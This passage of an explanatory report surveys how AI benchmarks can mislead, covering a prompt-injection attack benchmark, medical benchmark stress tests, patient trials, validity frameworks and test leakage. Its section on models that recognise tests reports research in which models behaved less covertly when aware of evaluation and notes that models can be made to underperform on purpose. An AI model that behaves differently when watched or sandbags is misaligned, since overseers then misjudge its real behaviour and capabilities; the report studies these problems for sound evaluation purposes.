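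Public competitions are another source of varied attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 attacks from such a competition, covering 41 harmful behaviours. Every attack had already worked on at least one of the models in the competition, so those models will tend to look worse on the benchmark than a new model that nobody has attacked, even if the new one is no more secure. The organisers also gave participating laboratories the complete data on attacks against their own models, to help make the models more robust. A later model from one of these laboratories may score well because its developers trained it against the same attacks. New attackers would have to test whether it resists others.

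## Medical benchmark scores and the use of AI advice by patients

Most medical benchmarks resemble exams in which the model receives a complete description of a case, sometimes with an image, and picks one of several answers. Someone who feels ill and asks a chatbot for advice may leave out an important symptom, get several possible explanations, and still have to decide whether to see a doctor. Exam scores partly hold up when researchers change the questions, but in a large British trial they barely predicted how well people did with the models' help.

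### Changes to the exam questions

Medical benchmarks that include images are supposed to test whether a model can read the images. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, checked this with five stress tests on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, all released in 2024 or 2025. The table shows the main results for two of them. Each question in the smaller sets has five possible answers, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

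| Change to the questions | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image (743 NEJM questions) | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.9% → 37.3% |
| Remove the image (1,141 JAMA questions) | 86.6% → 82.9% | 69.9% → 68.9% |
| Remove the image from 175 NEJM questions that can't be answered without it | 66.3% → 37.7% | 46.3% → 3.4% |
| Reorder the answers to those 175, no image | 37.7% → 32.0% | 3.4% → 0.6% |
| Replace all their wrong answers with irrelevant ones, no image | 37.7% → 20.0% | 3.4% → 2.3% |
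| Swap the image for one that makes a wrong answer right (40 NEJM questions) | 83.3% → 51.7% | 36.7% → 41.7% |

GPT-5 answered 37.7% of the 175 questions correctly without the images that clinicians considered essential. Its accuracy fell to chance when the wrong answers were replaced with irrelevant ones, so the original wrong answers must have helped it. They may hint at the right answer, or the list of answers may match a question in its training data, since many of these questions are online. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the image, which is what a patient should want, but these refusals put its score far below chance.

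Reordering the answers produced weaker evidence. After the change, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image but eight more with it, and Gu and colleagues accept that chance may explain such gains. These results give little evidence that the order of the answers matters when a model can see the image.

Swapping the image caused the largest drop for every model that took this test except GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o4-mini from 71.7% to 37.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that models have learned to link particular images with particular answers. But the new images came from a web search, and the researchers acknowledge that they may be harder to read. A useful control would replace each image with a new one of the same disease. If accuracy fell just as far, the models would have trouble with new images in general, not only with those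 that contradict a learned answer.

### What the average robustness score hides

Gu and colleagues combine the five tests into one robustness score. They give each model a fragility fᵢ between 0 and 1 on each test and calculate

R = (1/5) Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ)

For the image swap, fragility is the drop in accuracy divided by 100 percentage points, or zero if accuracy rises. For the 175 questions without their images, it is the model's accuracy above 20%, divided by 80 points. Applying all five formulas to the published results gives these scores:

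| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, all questions | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Image removed, questions that need it | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Answers reordered | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Wrong answers replaced | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Image swapped | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Readers cannot tell from GPT-5's average of 0.83 that it lost almost 32 points when the images were swapped. Even if it had got every question with a swapped image wrong, its average would still have been 0.73.

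GPT-4o gets a perfect score on the image swap, though it was wrong about six times in ten both before and after. As with some of the scores for reworded questions, a model that is consistently wrong counts as robust. Gu and colleagues plot the average to show that newer models are more brittle, but GPT-5 was still more accurate than GPT-4o on the swapped images (51.7% versus 41.7%).

The formulas also penalise some sensible behaviour. A model that read every image correctly and refused to guess without one would lose points because its accuracy would drop when the images were removed. A model also loses points if replacing plausible wrong answers with irrelevant ones improves its accuracy with the image, although this change makes the question easier for anyone. The separate results are informative, but the average isn't a sound basis for choosing a model.

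### What six medical benchmarks require

To find out what the benchmarks measure, Gu and colleagues had three board-certified clinicians rate each one on ten features, such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the text alone is enough to answer the questions. The clinicians agreed fairly well, with scores from 0.67 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Benchmark | Reasoning required | Need for the image | GPT-5's accuracy |
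|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | High | High | 80.9% |
| JAMA | High | Low | 86.6% |
| VQA-RAD | Low | High | 67.9% |
| PMC-VQA | Low | High | 58.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Low | High | Not applicable (report writing) |
| OmniMedVQA | Low | Low | 87.4% |

GPT-5 did best on the two benchmarks that depend least on images. A hospital that wants help with X-rays would learn little from those two scores, and averaging the scores from all the benchmarks would mix these two with the relevant ones.

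The ranking of models on question answering didn't carry over to report writing. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five question-answering benchmarks, but GPT-4o did better on all five metrics for writing chest X-ray reports. These metrics compare a model's report with a reference report, so style may explain part of the difference. MedVERSA, a model specialised in medical images, scored well above both.

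### Members of the public with a chatbot

None of these tests involved a patient. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark articles described earlier.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

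The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service. Participants read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

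| Task | Models alone | People using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | At most 34.5% | About 47% |
| Choose the right level of care | 56.3% | At most 44.2% | No significant difference from model users |

People who used a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, and no better at choosing where to go for help. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, an estimated 47% of the control group did.

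The gap between the models and their users was about 60 points for naming a condition. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because a response counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. That favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. For the level of care, which probably matters more to a patient's safety, the gap was about 12 points, and even without users, the models often got it wrong.

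The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of their conversations with users, compared with about 95% when they received the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of these users added more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

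Participants then had to choose from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing the correct suggestions.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also tested whether MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, would have predicted these results, using 236 of its questions on the same conditions. The models' MedQA accuracy was largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

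The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one.

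Simulated patients were a weak guide to which scenarios real people found difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on level of care, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulation had no predictive value. These estimates are imprecise, with ten scenarios per model, but they give no reason to use simulated patients in place of real ones.

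### Studies with newer systems

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using those models will do better too.

A more recent trial, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, had a much better result. Students with access to a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, of a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with access found the diagnosis and none of those without did. The trial had only 68 students, but the difference is too large to be chance. It shows that people can gain a lot from a model's advice, but it doesn't show that patients will, because medical students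 know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggestion fits.

Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, took the medical histories of 98 patients in a real clinic before they saw a doctor. ReachMD reports that the diagnosis eventually recorded in the patient's chart was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors who watched every conversation never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to up to six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

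AMIE's role also avoids both problems in the Oxford conversations. It asks the questions, so patients don't have to know which symptoms matter, and a doctor makes the decision. The results support claims about preparing for an appointment, but not about people using a chatbot to decide whether they need one.

Two larger trials come closer to providing the missing evidence. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a trial that would supply the comparison group. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial with 6,360 participants, compared members of the public using DeepSeek with others using a search engine. It finished in July 2025, and its results would directly test the Oxford findings in another country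 and with another model.

Researchers have also tested a consumer chatbot using written cases instead of real consumers. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied how urgently OpenAI's health chatbot recommended seeking care in 60 cases, each written in 16 versions. According to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, the chatbot was right in 93% of routine cases and 76.9% of urgent ones, but in only 35.2% of non-urgent cases and 48.4% of emergencies. In the other 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended slower care than the patient needed.

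The answer format may explain part of the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompts made the chatbot choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models in a constrained format and a more natural one. Accuracy was 63.6% in the constrained format and 70.1% in the natural one. The constrained format therefore makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, but they were still wrong about three times in ten in the natural format.

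### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, explain such gaps by the assumptions about users built into a benchmark. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that a doctor writes the question or that it arrives in one message. An evaluator can check them by comparing the benchmark with real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what happens next, for example that the patient follows the advice. Checking these requires data on people's decisions or health, which no set of questions and answers contains.

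If R_B is a model's performance on the benchmark and R_D its performance in use, Raman and colleagues split the difference into a contribution Γ from each assumption a:

R_D − R_B = Σₐ Γₐ

They illustrate this with the Oxford study, dropping one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Correct condition named | Change | Kind of assumption dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes one complete message | 95% | | |
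| A patient writes one message | 83% | −12 points | Task |
| A patient has a conversation with the model | 64% | −19 points | Task |
| The patient names the condition afterwards | 34% | −30 points | Outcome |

By this calculation, the score on a benchmark with realistic conversations would have been 64%, which is closer to what users achieved but still nearly double it. This is roughly consistent with the Oxford transcripts, in which models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations.

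The split between individual assumptions is only approximate, because each one's contribution depends on the order in which they are dropped. The last 30 points are what was left over, so they include anything else that differed, such as the length of people's lists. Raman and colleagues' general-audience article, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), attributes these points to whether patients follow the model's advice, which seems too narrow. Only about a third of the models' suggestions were right, so even a patient who trusted the model completely would have had to guess which one to believe. A model that ranked its suggestions clearly might recover some of those 30 points without any change in patients' trust.

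Raman and colleagues also argue that the gap doesn't come from badly designed benchmarks. This is true of the last step in the table, but by their own figures a different benchmark could have revealed about half of the gap. GPT-5's success on image questions without the images is also a problem with benchmark design.

Some of the performance lost in the conversation itself looks recoverable. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that raised diagnostic accuracy by up to about 27 points by asking follow-up questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, both models generally did better on back pain when given answers to a structured questionnaire than when given only the patient's main complaint.

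### A filled-in BenchmarkCard

To make such assumptions visible, Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards. A benchmark's designers answer a fixed set of factual questions about it once. Anyone who wants to use the score then adds whether each answer fits their own setting. This is a shortened version of their card for the Oxford scenarios, as a benchmark for models that advise patients directly:

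| Question | Kind of assumption | The benchmark | Does it hold for patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Three doctors, with four more reviewing | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partly, patients may omit or misreport symptoms |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No, patients go back and forth |
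| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What does the score measure? | Outcome | How often the model picks the right answer | No, the result depends on what the patient does |

The card doesn't show how much each mismatch matters, so Raman and colleagues recommend testing in stages. A developer first collects real conversations, measures how much performance drops on them, and improves the model until the drop is acceptable. The developer runs behavioural studies or randomised trials only after that, to test the outcome assumptions that seem most important and that earlier research hasn't settled.

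The cost of a trial like Oxford's is small for a company whose chatbot gives medical advice to the public. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time would add to that. A more serious concern than cost is that nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve decisions, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Their breakdown also rests on a single study.

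### User accuracy and the action taken

A claim that a chatbot helps patients needs, first of all, a measurement of how accurate people are after they have consulted it. This number means little without a control group:

benefit = accuracy of people with the chatbot − accuracy of people without it

The formula doesn't include the model's own accuracy. The benefit was about −14 points for naming a relevant condition in the Oxford study and +45 points for reaching the correct diagnosis among the rheumatology students.

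People who understand medical advice correctly may still not act on it sensibly, so evaluators should also measure whether they seek the right care in time. The Oxford participants chose a level of care for an imagined illness, which only approximates what they would do with real chest pain. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that experiments and surveys on symptom assessment relied largely on people's intentions rather than their actions. In Yun and Bickmore (2025), *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 30 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information reported following the advice, and 12 reported checking it elsewhere. The same chatbot could therefore affect two groups of users quite differently, depending on how many of them act on its mistakes.

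User ratings are a poor substitute for either measurement. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between models, while ten laypeople rated them all favourably. The sample was small, but Raman and colleagues cite a larger field study by Abaluck and others that supports the same conclusion. Health workers in that study liked notes written with a language model's help and reconsidered some of their diagnoses, but they became no better at ordering tests for the patients who needed them.

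### Harm-weighted error and patient groups

ChatGPT Health's average accuracy over the four levels of urgency is about 63%. This average treats an unnecessary doctor's appointment as just as bad as a delayed emergency. A harm-weighted error gives each mistake a weight w that reflects its likely consequences:

harm-weighted error = (1/N) Σᵢ w(care needed, care advised)

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports enough detail to try this on newer models. It scored 150 responses per model to questions about breathing problems. Suppose a response gets 1 penalty point for advice that is too cautious or for no clear advice, 3 for advice that isn't urgent enough, and 10 for advice that is far from urgent enough.

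| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| Of these, far from urgent enough | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Total harm points | 45 | 90 | 133 |
| Harm-weighted error | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Grok made about 2.2 times as many mistakes as ChatGPT but had three times its harm-weighted error. The weights are invented, and an evaluator should have doctors set them before seeing any results. Rare mistakes also make the metric noisy. Two responses account for 20 of ChatGPT's 45 points, and the differences in the most serious mistakes were not statistically significant.

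Researchers can also report serious mistakes separately. The NOHARM study did this with 100 clinical cases and a panel of 29 physicians. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) summarizes the study and gives rates of potentially severe harm from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These rates describe the advice, not injuries to patients, who may ignore bad advice or misapply good advice.

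Evaluators should also report results by patient group, which they can test, for example, by changing only the description of the patient. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models the same account of a two-week headache with blurred vision, 30 times for each of seven patient descriptions, and reports that the models treated the symptoms with unequal urgency. A test that uses one set of symptoms can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is.

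This method also misses differences in how people describe their symptoms and use the answers, which only a trial with real users can measure. Such a trial has to be large. If the 600 responses from one Oxford group were split evenly among ten patient groups, the accuracy for each patient group would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

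## How to judge whether a benchmark is sufficient for a claim

The Oxford trial undermined MedQA scores as evidence about patients, but not as a measure of how well models answer exam questions. A benchmark can be sufficient for one claim and nearly useless for another, so an evaluator has to judge the benchmark and the claim together. Freiesleben and Zezulka have adapted a method for doing this from educational testing, where researchers have long argued about what they can infer about a student from an exam result.

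### A four-step argument

The method starts with stating exactly what one wants to infer from a score. The evaluator then lists the conditions under which the inference would be valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. The narrower claim may need another round. In symbols,

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. A benchmark supplies only M, and the person making the claim has to defend A.

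Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five inferences that people commonly draw, each with its own conditions.

| Inference | What it says | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on more cases from the same source | The test cases are independent of the model, are random draws from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and data, and the metric is informative about other metrics |
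| Conceptualisation | The score describes the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, the data represent its full range, and the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | The best score so far is close to the best possible | The models are diverse enough, the dataset is large enough, and it contains the relevant information |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

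Even a famous benchmark can fail the condition about metrics. The ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's example, a model shown a miniature schnauzer gets full marks for guessing that breed even if its other four guesses are a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. A model gets no credit if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, and a mailbox and street sign that could well be in the photo. They would use ImageNet to compare models but not to estimate how often a model is right about images in general, partly because of this scoring and partly because rankings carried over to new photos better than accuracy did.

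Freiesleben and Zezulka take their example of a predictability inference from sociology. In 2017, the Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict how 15-year-olds and their families were faring, using 15 years of survey data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for job loss. The low scores may be partly due to the data, since the survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and interviews with 40 of the families later turned up influences it had missed. One teenager, for instance, had better grades than predicted thanks to a strong social network outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, not that nobody can predict such outcomes.

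It would be the same mistake in robustness research to infer from Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks that no defence can work, because they tested none that restrict what an agent may do.

### Why a broader claim needs more evidence

A claim about more cases from the same source has to meet three conditions. Extending the claim to other benchmarks, then to the task in general, and then to a decision raises the total to 11. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be a 73% chance that all three held and a 31% chance that all 11 did.

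These percentages only illustrate the direction of the effect, because real conditions can depend on one another and be partly met. Freiesleben and Zezulka also present their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a weaker condition is sometimes enough. For example, researchers who reuse a test set for years violate strict independence, but they can still get a good estimate if the test set is large enough.

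Suppose the maker of the clinic's email program tests it on 400 emails from one clinic, and it sorts 368 (92%) correctly. The company then advertises that the program is at least 90% accurate at any clinic and that staff therefore no longer need to check its work. This claim involves every inference in the table except predictability, since the company does not say that the program is as accurate as any program could be.

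| Inference | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The emails are private and the company chose them at random | The 95% interval runs from 89% to 95% |
| Extrapolation | 91% on 100 emails from a clinic nearby | 78% on 100 emails from a clinic where many patients write in a second language |
| Conceptualisation | Nearly every email fits one of the three labels | Some emails contain two requests, and the program can give only one label |
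| Decision | Most mistakes only delay a reply | Five of the 32 mistakes would have cancelled an appointment the patient wanted |

The evidence roughly supports the claim that the program correctly sorts about nine in ten single-request emails at clinics with similar patients, and that staff should confirm every cancellation. This claim is less useful for advertising the program, but a clinic manager could act on it.

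### Starting from the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) first distinguishes claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on a particular exam, from claims about a construct, an abstract property such as reasoning ability, which can only be inferred. The evaluator then checks whether the benchmark measures what the claim is about. If it measures something else, the evaluator has to show either that the score predicts the criterion directly or that the two are connected through a construct.

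The answers determine which of five kinds of validity need the most work. A test has content validity if it covers the relevant material, criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome or agree with an established standard, and consequential validity if acting on the scores has the intended effects. The other two kinds are construct validity and external validity. The main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

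| Claim based on a GPQA score | What the claim is about | What needs the most evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | The criterion that GPQA measures | Content and external validity |
| The model will do well on PhD qualifying exams | A different criterion | Criterion validity as well |
| The model has a general ability to reason | A construct | All five kinds, especially construct validity |

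Experts wrote the GPQA questions, and experts answer them much better than other people do, which supports the claim about multiple-choice questions. The claim about qualifying exams needs a comparison of models' GPQA scores with their results on such exams, which the GPQA paper doesn't contain. The claim about reasoning needs evidence that GPQA covers the different parts of reasoning, and that its scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't mainly reflect memorised facts. Salaudeen and colleagues add that psychologists make such arguments using a theory of how abilities relate to one another and to test results. No accepted theory of this kind exists for AI.

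The main point of both methods is that validity is a property of an inference drawn from a benchmark, not of the benchmark itself. Both also involve validating repeatedly and, preferably, narrowing a claim instead of discarding an imperfect test.

Freiesleben and Zezulka start from the score, so their evaluator first checks whether it is a good estimate of anything. Their conditions are also more exact about statistics. Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim and can skip steps it doesn't need. If GPQA scores reliably predicted exam results, they would accept GPQA for that purpose even if nobody could say what ability it measures. This is efficient, but a prediction can fail without warning when nobody knows why it worked. Predictions based on accuracy on blurred photos failed this way for models trained on blurred photos.

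The distinction between criterion and construct is especially useful for robustness claims. "The model loses at most five points of accuracy in fog" is a claim about a criterion, and the comparison of artificially corrupted street scenes with real bad weather tested criterion validity. "The model is robust" is a claim about a construct until the speaker specifies which property is robust, to what changes, and within what tolerance. Specifying these usually takes less effort than validating the construct, so an evaluator can reasonably start with Salaudeen and colleagues' questions and then use Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions to check the claim that remains.

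### What benchmark designers report

Benchmark builders would have to supply much of the evidence for these conditions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles and found that only about half gave any evidence of construct validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

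| Practice | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Choose test cases only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Choose some test cases for that reason | A further 27.0% |
| Use random sampling for at least some test cases | 17.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

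Concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness, accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. The low figures for random sampling and statistics are the most worrying for an evaluator, because they bear on whether results generalise, and most of the other inferences depend on that.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also used a lenient standard for evidence of construct validity, counting authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything published since 2024.

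Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

- Define what the benchmark measures, and measure its parts separately.
- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose test cases that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Check whether models have seen the test cases in training.
- Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
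- Analyse the errors models make.
- Justify why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability in question.

They apply the eight recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and conclude that it is generally valid for school maths but that its link to "logical reasoning" needs a clearer explanation. The recommendations mainly help with generalisation and conceptualisation. A designer who follows all eight still can't tell a tax office or a hospital whether the score will hold there, because that depends on facts about those places.

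### Whether one number represents the parts

A benchmark can cover a broad task and still produce a score that describes only part of it. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY to detect this. They group together questions to which a model responds similarly and calculate its accuracy on each group. If wᵢ is group i's share of the questions, aᵢ the accuracy on it, μ the overall accuracy and k the number of groups, then

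Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY = −(1/log k) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Kᵢ is 1 for a group whose accuracy equals the average and falls as its accuracy moves away from the average. The last line is an entropy, so HARMONY ranges from 0, when one group dominates, to 1, when the weights pᵢ are equal.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences. When they removed very similar questions, accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, which had high HARMONY, but often changed significantly on the biomedical benchmark PubMedQA. Part of this contrast may come from the procedure, which removed as few as 5% of the questions from the most harmonious benchmarks and up to half from the least harmonious. The researchers also separately analyzed how much the share of questions removed matters.

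A weakness of HARMONY is that it can give the same result for large and small gaps between groups' accuracies. This happens because b, the value that determines how fast Kᵢ shrinks, is proportional to the typical spread of those accuracies, with a minimum of two percentage points.

| Accuracy on three groups | Sizes of the groups | Average accuracy | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68%, 70%, 72% | Equal | 70% | 0.98 |
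| 50%, 70%, 90% | Equal | 70% | 0.98 |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 90%, 5%, 5% of questions | 70% | 0.36 |

HARMONY is low only in the last row, although the middle row is the only one where the average is a poor summary. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend HARMONY to describe how performance is distributed, not how large the gaps are, and recommend it as a supplement to results for each group. A low value is a good reason to look at those results, but they are worth checking even when the value is high.

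In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (posted in 2026), Kearns (2025) tries to work out from many scores which underlying abilities the tests share. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why some test results rise and fall together. For 4,395 language models and 19 sets of tasks, this method mostly found one dominant factor, which appeared to represent model size. Kearns therefore explicitly included size in the calculation and obtained several abilities with a plausible interpretation, such as keeping track of changes over several steps.

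Kearns tested the approach by predicting results on each set of tasks from results on the others. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the difference came from a single set of tasks. The new method did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but if each method were equally likely to win on each set, the new one would win at least 12 about 18% of the time. These results don't justify Kearns's claim that the method is "the first viable option" for quantifying construct validity. The general approach is still promising because it could show whether two benchmarks that supposedly measure the same ability really do.

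### Models that recognise tests

All these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. A language model may behave differently if it detects an artificial scenario or a familiar question format.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

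A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not behave differently if it does. But when Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025) tested whether OpenAI models would secretly break rules or withhold information, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Experiments that varied this awareness indicated that it made covert behaviour less frequent.

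Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 60% of the test cases, the measured rate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

In real use, where the model rarely treats its input as a test, the rate would be close to 10%. More test cases would make the 5.2% figure more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an evaluator can run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from real files or conversations, and compare the results. If behaviour differs, the score from the obvious test should not support a claim about real use. If behaviour is the same, the evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because the model may have recognised both as tests. This comparison is better than just discarding the cases in which the model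 mentions a test, because the model may recognise a test without writing so, and the cases it recognises are probably more contrived than the others. Monitoring after release gives the most direct evidence, but it comes too late to prevent the first failures.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for some claims than for others. Recognising a maths test does little to help a model score higher unless it has seen the questions before, but the model could score lower on purpose. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests. A model that did this on a test of dangerous capabilities would look less capable than it is.

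### Leaked test cases

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. The test cases are then no longer independent of the model. If a share c of the questions has leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the rest is a, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a = 70% and c = 20%, the score is 76%, which is six points above a. That difference could easily change which of two similar models ranks first.

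Leakage can happen without an exact copy of the benchmark. Bean and colleagues point out that models may have memorised partial answers or closely related material. Even if no model has seen the questions, developers can adapt to a popular benchmark by keeping whichever training methods raise the score. Reusing old material adds to the risk, and 42.6% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review reused data from existing benchmarks.

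One way to look for leakage is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Models did significantly worse on a new set modelled on GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, and Bean and colleagues consider the drop a likely sign of leakage. A drop alone doesn't prove leakage, because the new questions may be harder, as the photos in the rebuilt ImageNet test set were.

Comparing models from before and after the benchmark's publication helps separate the two explanations. Suppose an older model, trained before the questions appeared, scores 60% on them and 56% on the new ones, while a later model scores 85% and 71%. The older model can't have seen either set, so its four-point drop suggests the new questions are slightly harder. The later model's score drops 14 points, and leakage may explain roughly ten of them. The estimate is rough because the same increase in difficulty can lower the scores of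 more and less accurate models by different amounts.

Leakage can distort a robustness score in either direction. If a model has memorised the original questions but not their reworded versions, the gap between its two scores exaggerates its sensitivity to wording. If its training data also included the disturbance being tested, as when a web-trained model is tested on blurred photos, it may look robust to new conditions even though it was trained on them.

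Designers can keep some questions private, generate new ones automatically, or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Bean and colleagues recommend both private questions and a canary string for GSM8K. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Researchers found the faulty tasks in AgentDojo because the benchmark was public.

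### What the EU AI Act asks for

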